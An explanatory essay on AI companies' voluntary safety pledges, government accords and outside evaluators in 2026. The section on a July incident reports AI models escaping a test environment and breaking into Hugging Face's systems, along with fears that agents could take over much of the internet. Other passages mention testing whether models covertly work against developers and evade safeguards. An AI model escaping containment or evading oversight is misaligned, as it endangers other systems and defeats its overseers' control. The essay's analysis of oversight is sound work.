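Embedded evaluators are a better signal because they can find things that embarrass their host. The strength of the signal depends on what they get to see, and thezvi thinks their access has so far fallen short of the promise.

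Signalling also conflicts with the race to the top. OpenAI promised to bring in evaluators the day Amodei announced Anthropic's plan. If both companies carry out the plan properly, the industry becomes safer, but Anthropic no longer stands out. A developer that wanted only the reputation would then need to find another measure and have little private reason to spend more on the first one.

### Forestalling or shaping a law

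Companies sometimes restrain themselves to make legislation unnecessary. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) analyses how this can deter political action when organising is costly for the public. Suppose a law would give people protection worth 10, but campaigning for it would cost them 4. If companies voluntarily provide protection worth slightly more than 6, the law would add less than 4, so the campaign isn't worthwhile. The companies provide little more than 6 instead of 10, and the public is no worse off, because the law would have left it with only 6 after the cost of the campaign.

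How much the companies offer depends on the cost of the campaign. If campaigners need to spend only 1, the companies have to provide more than 9. If campaigners would need to spend over 10, the threat isn't credible and the companies don't have to offer anything. Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and found that a greater threat led companies to cut their releases. Membership may also reflect what local customers and employees want, so their preferences could also have contributed to the cuts.

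Preventing a law also benefits companies that do nothing to prevent it, so this motive can keep an industry cooperating only if each company believes that its own refusal to cooperate might bring the law about.

In September 2026 the threat of federal legislation was hard to judge. TimesLIVE reported that Senator Mark Warner wanted Congress to set AI safety standards by the end of the year, while President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Zuckerberg and Huang argued against coordination or new rules and did not offer a joint scheme instead, which makes sense if their companies think legislation is unlikely.

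Other developers asked for legislation. Days before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, including common testing and incident reporting. In November Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development overall.

A company is unlikely to draft legislation if it only wants to prevent it. It might well want to shape the law, though, since one that resembles its existing practice would cost it little and its rivals more. Anthropic says it has already taken first steps towards following all five principles. But Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants to keep liability intact. Both would burden Anthropic, so a wish for the lightest possible rules doesn't explain his proposal very well.

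### The July incident and the call to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

The incident exposed a gap in the motives Zuckerberg and Huang rely on. Liability depends on the harm done, so a company is liable for very little after a near miss, even one that reveals a serious danger. Amodei worried mainly about what a more capable group of agents would do if it behaved the same way. He thought such a group might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including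 at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

He published these arguments on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The incident was one of his two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which might soon outpace people's ability to control the results. Under the pacing he proposes, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers now need to study.

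The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do whatever its rivals did.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

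One company can take only the first step on its own. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. In Askell and colleagues' terms, coordination reduces a careful company's exposure. Amodei also wrote, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that laws take time and that companies should meanwhile set standards together voluntarily.

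The response was unusually quick. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted nine hours in which the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace. Their endorsements and the replies of other executives over the next few days committed them to very different things:

| Executive | View of a coordinated slowdown | Measures announced or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | In favour | Embedded evaluators and regular reports on unexpected AI behaviour |
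| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | In favour | Had suggested that competitors test one another's models before release |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | In favour, with details to settle | Had proposed an industry-wide standards body |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Sympathetic, but opposed to control by a few companies | A code of conduct for Microsoft's own models |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against | Each company should ensure its own safety |
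| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against | Market forces and existing law |

Altman's reply risked the most of these, because evaluators may find things OpenAI would rather keep private. OpenAI had also paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in September. Altman said slower progress would be worth its considerable drawbacks. Musk's endorsement was only the words "Dario is right", which a careless company could have posted as easily. His earlier proposal would require more of developers. He thinks competitors would find problems that officials miss and would have an incentive to keep one another honest, though they would also have an incentive to exaggerate a problem that delayed a rival's model.

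The executives' motives are harder to establish. The July incident threatened the whole industry's reputation, and the resignations at Anthropic had just drawn wide attention. But the incident was also new evidence about the danger, so people who cared only about safety would have changed their minds at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI had also both filed confidential paperwork to sell shares to the public, which further complicates the question. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists marketing ahead of the share sale among the common readings of Amodei's essay, though he chooses to take the essay at face value. A promise to slow down is an unusual way to attract investors, and The Business Times wondered how those eager for profits would react. But it could appeal to investors who fear an accident or a harsh law more than a delay.

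### The charge of entrenching incumbents

Some critics think the leading companies want safety rules because the rules would shut out smaller competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, asked why a few dominant Silicon Valley firms should set standards for the whole world, and called the plan "a cartel by any other name". The Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times similarly claimed that Amodei wanted to hold back China's AI development through "regulatory monopolies".

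The economic argument is that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. If a rule requires audits and paperwork that cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue to comply, while a start-up with $100 million spends 20 per cent. The large company might support the rule even if it made nobody safer, because it could recover the $20 million by taking the start-up's customers. An established company's willingness to pay for a rule is therefore weak evidence that it cares about safety.

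Amodei calls the accusation that he wants to control the industry an "outrageous lie". He can also point out that his proposals target frontier companies and leave most start-ups alone, and that Anthropic took on evaluators before any rule bound its competitors. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would have waited for the rule. But Gomez's complaint is partly about who writes the standards, and Anthropic's willingness to follow its own proposals doesn't address that.

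The investor David Sacks had a different objection. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that companies afraid of superintelligence could simply agree not to build it, and that making their restraint conditional on the regulations they prefer would look like blackmail. The employees' statement contains the usual reply, that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. This is a good reply for a long slowdown but less convincing for a short one, since OpenAI paused the training of a leading model for two weeks by itself.

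Askell and colleagues point out that companies can agree not to undercut one another on safety and still compete in research and development. Embedded evaluators and common tests fit this description. A limit on the rate of progress doesn't, because it restrains what developers compete on and could hurt customers as an ordinary cartel would. The cartel charge is therefore much stronger against Amodei's second step than against his first. The second step isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because a limit could both protect incumbents and prevent a disaster.

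The critics also have their own interests in the dispute. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and would probably sell fewer if those developers slowed down, and Cohere competes with the companies it accuses. Nadella wants countries, academics and other companies to have a say, which would also suit Microsoft if it wants to avoid depending on a single AI supplier. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argued that a few companies couldn't solve AI safety in private, and his company asked to join Anthropic's evaluator programme.

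Incumbents could make their case more credible by accepting terms that a would-be cartel would refuse, such as outside control of the standards or an exemption for small developers. An exemption would have to end before a small developer's models became as dangerous as the leaders', and that developer might then object that the rules started to apply to it just as it was becoming a serious competitor.

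## Pledges made at a government's invitation

The executives who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 did so separately and on different terms. A government can bring companies closer to agreement without passing a law. It can gather them, give them a common text and a deadline, and publish the names of those who sign, which also shows who did not.

### How an invitation changes the decision

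A company that signs a pledge alongside its rivals doesn't have to go first and hope that they follow. The shared text saves the companies from bargaining over what each will do, and a deadline lets outsiders see which ones have kept their pledges.

Publishing the names gives companies a reason not to refuse. In the Amsterdam game with a return of 0.4, the fourth player gets 12.5 tokens more by staying out than by joining the other three. The loss of goodwill from a public refusal would change that player's decision only if it outweighed those 12.5 tokens. If members had to contribute only 2 tokens each instead of 20, the fourth player would lose just 1.7 tokens by joining, and mild embarrassment would be enough. An invitation therefore works best for pledges that demand little, and a government that wants every company to sign has a reason to weaken the text.

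A government can also hint at what will happen if voluntary action fails. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a set of pledges and said the administration was preparing an executive order and planned to pursue legislation. The threat was weaker in 2026. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, President Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse.

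### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. They promised to:

- test models before release, partly with independent experts
- share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
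- help outsiders to find and report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content
- publish what their models can and can't do
- study the risks of AI to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the scope changed between the first two rounds. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so it did not apply to a new model that was slightly weaker. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. No one was responsible for monitoring either version.

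The next pledges came on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where 16 organisations from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia each promised to publish a safety framework before the following AI summit, held in France in February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each framework to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do on reaching one. In the extreme, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. Signatories could change their approach later if they published their reasons, and they could withhold commercially sensitive details.

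Anyone can look for a published framework, so the first part of the Seoul promise was easy to check. An earlier promise, made at the Bletchley summit in 2023, was harder to follow up. Four developers agreed there to open their models to testing before release, but three of them had not yet given the British government's institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

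### The Accord of September 2026

The White House hosted the signing of the Accord on Super Intelligence, but the idea came from one of the companies. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta talked with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests, and he and administration officials helped shape the text.

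Earlier that month both men had opposed a coordinated slowdown. The Accord is compatible with that position, because it makes each company responsible for its own technology and doesn't limit how fast any of them may develop it. The Accord could also be an attempt to forestall a stricter law by offering something milder. But that can't be every signatory's motive, because Amodei, who also signed, proposed binding legislation in November.

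The signatories committed themselves to four layers of control, whose wording The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
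2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Executives from the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir also attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times.

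Microsoft and Amazon had both signed pledges in 2023 and at Seoul, so they don't avoid pledges in general. Nadella had objected that month to a few companies controlling AI safety, which may explain Microsoft's absence. Still, two of the largest technology companies publicly refused a pledge that required little of them. The embarrassment can't have mattered much to them, and a government would need a stronger inducement to get companies to sign a more demanding pledge.

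The three sets of pledges compare as follows:

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 at first, later 20 | 6 |
| Main promise | Eight commitments on testing, security and public information | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Four layers of control |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | None at first; dates added in December 2026 |
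| Built-in check | None | Each company reports on itself | An auditor that each company hires, and a committee of its board |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The Accord is the only one of the three in which companies promised to let an outsider assess their controls as a whole. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings. The Accord also doesn't specify what an auditor would be able to see.

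### The Super Intelligence Force and its milestones

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so the report would be due around the start of February 2027.

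The Force met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed dates with them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five milestones:

| What each company should have | Due |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
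| Minimum internal standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent board members (intended, not promised) | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the Accord easier to check, but some of the milestones are easy to meet. A company can hire an auditor by signing a contract, and the Accord sets no date by which the auditor must finish. Each company writes its own minimum standards. Many developers already had internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring point out, so the first milestone may require some of them to do very little. For the board review, the companies promise only that they "will aim to have" the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA.

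None of the deadlines had arrived by the first week of December. The clearest progress came from OpenAI, which in November announced agreements with four outside evaluators and linked them to the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
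- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

OpenAI could reasonably say it has met the second milestone early, because the Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator". But the four assignments focus on alignment and monitoring, while the Accord's controls also cover biological and chemical threats. Under these assignments, nobody has yet been hired to assess all of OpenAI's controls. Anthropic may count the embedded evaluators it promised before the Accord toward this milestone. It is less clear what Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have done.

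Together, the Accord and the Force have some of the features of an institution, including shared rules, officials who meet the members, and a schedule. Whether they amount to one depends largely on what happens in January if a company has missed a deadline. The Force could publish a list of which companies met each milestone. This would take almost no effort, and public pressure is the only means of enforcement that an invitation provides.

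### How the 2023 signatories scored

No government checked whether companies kept the 2023 commitments, so researchers did. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the original document. For example, they split the commitment on model weights into three: whether the company described its cybersecurity for weights, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to staff who needed it.

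The team then searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it satisfied the indicators. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 75.6 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. A company's score is the share of indicators it satisfied. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 (83.3 per cent), and Apple satisfied 4 (13.3 per cent). The average was 53.3 per cent.

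| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | 6 | 74.4% |
| Not members | 10 | 40.7% |

Early signatories did much better than late ones, and members of the Forum did better than non-members, but these findings largely overlap because the six members are the July 2023 group without Inflection. Inflection signed early, did not join the Forum and scored 36.7 per cent, which is typical of the later group. One company is limited evidence, but its score suggests that signing early made little difference by itself. The other six are large or well-funded developers, with more staff to do safety work and write about it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better.

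Some points were easy to earn. Eight of the companies received the full score for marking AI-generated content because they made no image or audio models. All 16 earned a point for having a forum to share information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. A company without image or audio models therefore started with 5 out of 30 points, or 17 per cent.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. Eleven scored zero, and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, but only the first can be right, because the average can't exceed 20.8 per cent if the other five companies each satisfied at most two of the three indicators. Some of the low scores may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, since describing defences in detail helps thieves. Some of the zeros went to companies that mostly don't develop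 models and have few weights to protect.

Other low scores are harder to excuse. Companies averaged 34.4 per cent for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, although a reward for reporting flaws is useful only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government in a way that satisfied the researchers, through agreements that gave the AI Safety Institute access to their models.

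The scores may understate what companies did, because companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence of it. They may also overstate it, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also did something that worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

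The scores also don't measure what the pledge achieved. Every company published its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to attract customers. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to know what each company did before it signed, or compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making such a commitment, companies publish a report on what they changed.

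### Who kept the Seoul promise

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original 16 signatories of the Seoul commitment after its February 2025 deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six of the 16 got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

Some companies published later, and by December 2025, 12 of the signatories, which now numbered 20, had a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The eight without one included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports. The other five appear to be Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, IBM and Samsung, based on an earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM and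 Samsung had published related documents that METR did not count.

A common deadline probably helped get frameworks published. METR's first survey, in August 2024, covered only three frameworks, and the number quadrupled over the next 16 months. But the European Union and California also wrote frameworks into their rules during this period, so some companies may have published because they expected to need one.

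The promise also covered the frameworks' contents. Signatories had agreed that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't control. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 frameworks and for halting deployment in nine, but only six contained both. So fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had published conditions for stopping at both stages.

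*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied a much stricter standard to the same 12 frameworks, scoring them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting one another's practices.

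These percentages can't be compared with those for the 2023 commitments, because Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of conduct and gave credit for minimal steps, while Stelling and colleagues judged only the text and measured it against mature industries. A company might behave better or worse than its framework suggests. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing serious steps like pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that such vague wording would often prevent outsiders from determining whether a company had kept its word.

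In both cases, universities and nonprofits did the checking, and neither the signatories nor the governments that had invited the pledges paid for it. This avoids the second-order free-rider problem, because the companies don't have to fund their own monitors. However, these monitors have no right to see anything a company hasn't published.

### Broken promises as consumer deception

A voluntary pledge can still have legal consequences for the company that makes it. The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, it must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, whether or not the law required the statement. Suppose a signatory of the Accord told customers that an independent auditor had checked its safety controls, when the auditor had only signed a contract. Customers could have bought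 the product because of that false claim, and the FTC could act on it.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also intends to question senior executives under oath. The request for marketing materials is the most relevant to pledges because it would let the FTC compare what the companies told the public with what they did. But the inquiry arose from incidents in which models broke into other systems, and there is no sign that it concerns the Accord or the earlier commitments.

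The remedy has several weaknesses. Many pledges are too vague to be false. A company that promised "robust" controls can point to whatever controls it has, and one that said it would "aim" to hold a board meeting has not lied if the meeting doesn't happen. A broken promise isn't necessarily deceptive either, because the company may have meant it at the time. A company that announces it is dropping a commitment also no longer misleads anyone who hears the announcement.

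Penalties are also limited. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order against repeating the conduct, and can seek fines if the company breaks that order. In 2021 the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* also ended the agency's main way of recovering money for consumers directly in federal court. California's law on frontier AI is more direct, requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Fines are at most $1 million per violation, which is very little to a frontier developer, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

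Stronger enforcement could make pledges worse by giving companies a reason to be vague. Suppose a precise promise improves a company's reputation by 5 and a vague one improves it by 3, but only the precise one carries an expected legal cost of 4. The company's net gain is 1 from the precise promise and 3 from the vague one, so its lawyers will recommend the vague one. The company could also decline to sign. Enforcement, like the penalties in the Amsterdam game, applies only to members, so it can't be used against Microsoft and Amazon over an accord they never joined.

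Political will is also uncertain. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Duball noticed that his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI included the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, attended the meeting on 3 December that set the milestones. If a signatory misrepresents whether it has met them, he would have to decide whether to pursue it over dates he helped to set.

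State attorneys general have their own consumer protection laws, and eight of them sued OpenAI under those laws in October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. That case is about young users' safety and mental health rather than a broken safety pledge, so a court has yet to decide whether promises like those in the Accord are specific enough to enforce.

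## Testing by outsiders

Signatories to the Accord have until 31 December 2026 to sign a contract with an outside auditor. How much the auditor can find out depends on how much time it has, what the company shows it, who pays and what it may publish. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law requires third-party evaluation, which is testing of a model or a company's safety practices by a body outside the company. The company and the auditor therefore negotiate the terms, and the company usually has more bargaining power.

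### One test from start to finish

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The developer normally starts the process, because nobody else can give access to an unreleased model. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, developers ask for these tests because outsiders can confirm a company's safety claims, bring independent methods and supply expertise that its own staff lack.

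OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got only four, spread over six calendar days. AEF-1, the standard it follows, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had access to OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

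The kind of access matters as well as the time. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will use, and for versions without safety filters or safety training. The unfiltered versions show what a user could get by defeating the safeguards. In the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, SecureBio's biologists found that without the filters the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. SecureBio tested the safeguards separately, after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group.

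SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others. It discloses which arrangement applied in every public report, and it refuses any payment that depends on the results. Before publishing, it sends the developer a draft. The developer can identify confidential business information for removal, but can't have a result removed for being unfavourable.

Evaluators also withhold some findings for safety reasons. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and built a working attack on it. Irregular left out the technical details because some of the flaws it reports may still be present in systems in use.

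The developer then decides what to do with the results. It can add safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead without changes, and the evaluator cannot stop the release. OpenAI strengthened its protections for Astra mainly because the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, so it is hard to tell whether SecureBio's four days of testing changed anything.

### The AEF-1 standard

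The public knows about those four days because of AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve evaluation organisations, published this standard in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce is a nonprofit evaluator that founded the Forum and chairs it. AEF-1 sets out minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, with a checklist that the evaluator fills in and publishes. The conditions come under five headings:

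1. The evaluator has enough access, time and resources.
2. It minimises conflicts of interest and discloses those that remain, and the developer has no organisational or financial control over it.
3. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the write-up.
4. It describes its methods and results in enough detail for readers to interpret them.
5. It protects sensitive information without hiding bad results.

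AEF-1 did not get SecureBio more time. It applies to evaluators, who can insist on 20 days only by refusing the job. If one evaluator refuses alone, the developer can hire someone less demanding or release the model without that test. If every qualified evaluator refused, the developer would have to give them more time or admit that no outsider had tested its model. Evaluators have a free-rider problem of their own, since each would like the others to refuse while it keeps its access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

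The conflict-of-interest rules have gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist covers staff who work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation, but not those who recently left such a company or are discussing a job at one. One of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR in the autumn of 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

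AEF-1 also bars control by the company under evaluation but does not explicitly bar control by its competitors. Goodfire, one of the four evaluators that OpenAI announced in November, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

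He found the job talks in METR's own list of disclosures, so in that case readers could learn about the conflict even though the checklist had missed it. Stricter rules would also exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Bak-Coleman cites a rule from American heart associations that may be a workable compromise. An expert with ties to a competing product can join the discussion of a guideline but can't vote on the recommendations that product affects.

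### How much assurance a test gives

"Independently tested" can mean four days of testing through a chat interface or several months of testing inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
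|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training records, unredacted safety documents, interviews across the company | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
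| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and decision-making | Not yet feasible |

An auditor working at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can find honest mistakes but will probably miss deliberate deception. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out serious deception, which is the kind of assurance rival states would want from a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. SecureBio's Astra test was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit and covered one area of risk.

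The levels apply to whole companies because a good result for one model can mislead. A company may have a well-protected public model and a more dangerous internal one that the auditor never sees. It may also store its model weights so carelessly that a thief could take them and run the model without safeguards.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the co-authors, and their organisations could get more work if developers adopted the proposal. But the proposal would also constrain them with waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and with an official body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

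### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's autumn review of Anthropic went much deeper than a pre-release test. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The review was closer to AAL-2 in length and access, but it focused mainly on how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating and didn't cover every risk at the company. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

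Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed a lot from the published version. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's warning that the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because a rival that copied Anthropic's methods would add to the danger METR was describing. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement, so METR's independence matters more than it would if the evidence were public.

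METR is funded by donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies. But the companies give it free use of their models, and METR has disclosed that this and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". It has also disclosed that it shares a building with some AI company staff, and that people on one project had close personal relationships with such staff. David Sacks has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the whole Forum, tracing most of its members to the same network of donors and former AI company staff.

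METR did publish an uncomfortable finding, that Anthropic was speeding up shortly after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and just before the company was due to sell shares to the public. But the finding also supports Amodei's argument that AI is accelerating AI research and that somebody has to control the pace, so it is weaker evidence of METR's independence than a finding Anthropic had no reason to welcome.

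### Evaluators inside the company

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to host embedded evaluators, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as the first. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the evaluators will have employee-like access, which will let them test models and their safeguards, watch models during training, follow release decisions and talk directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

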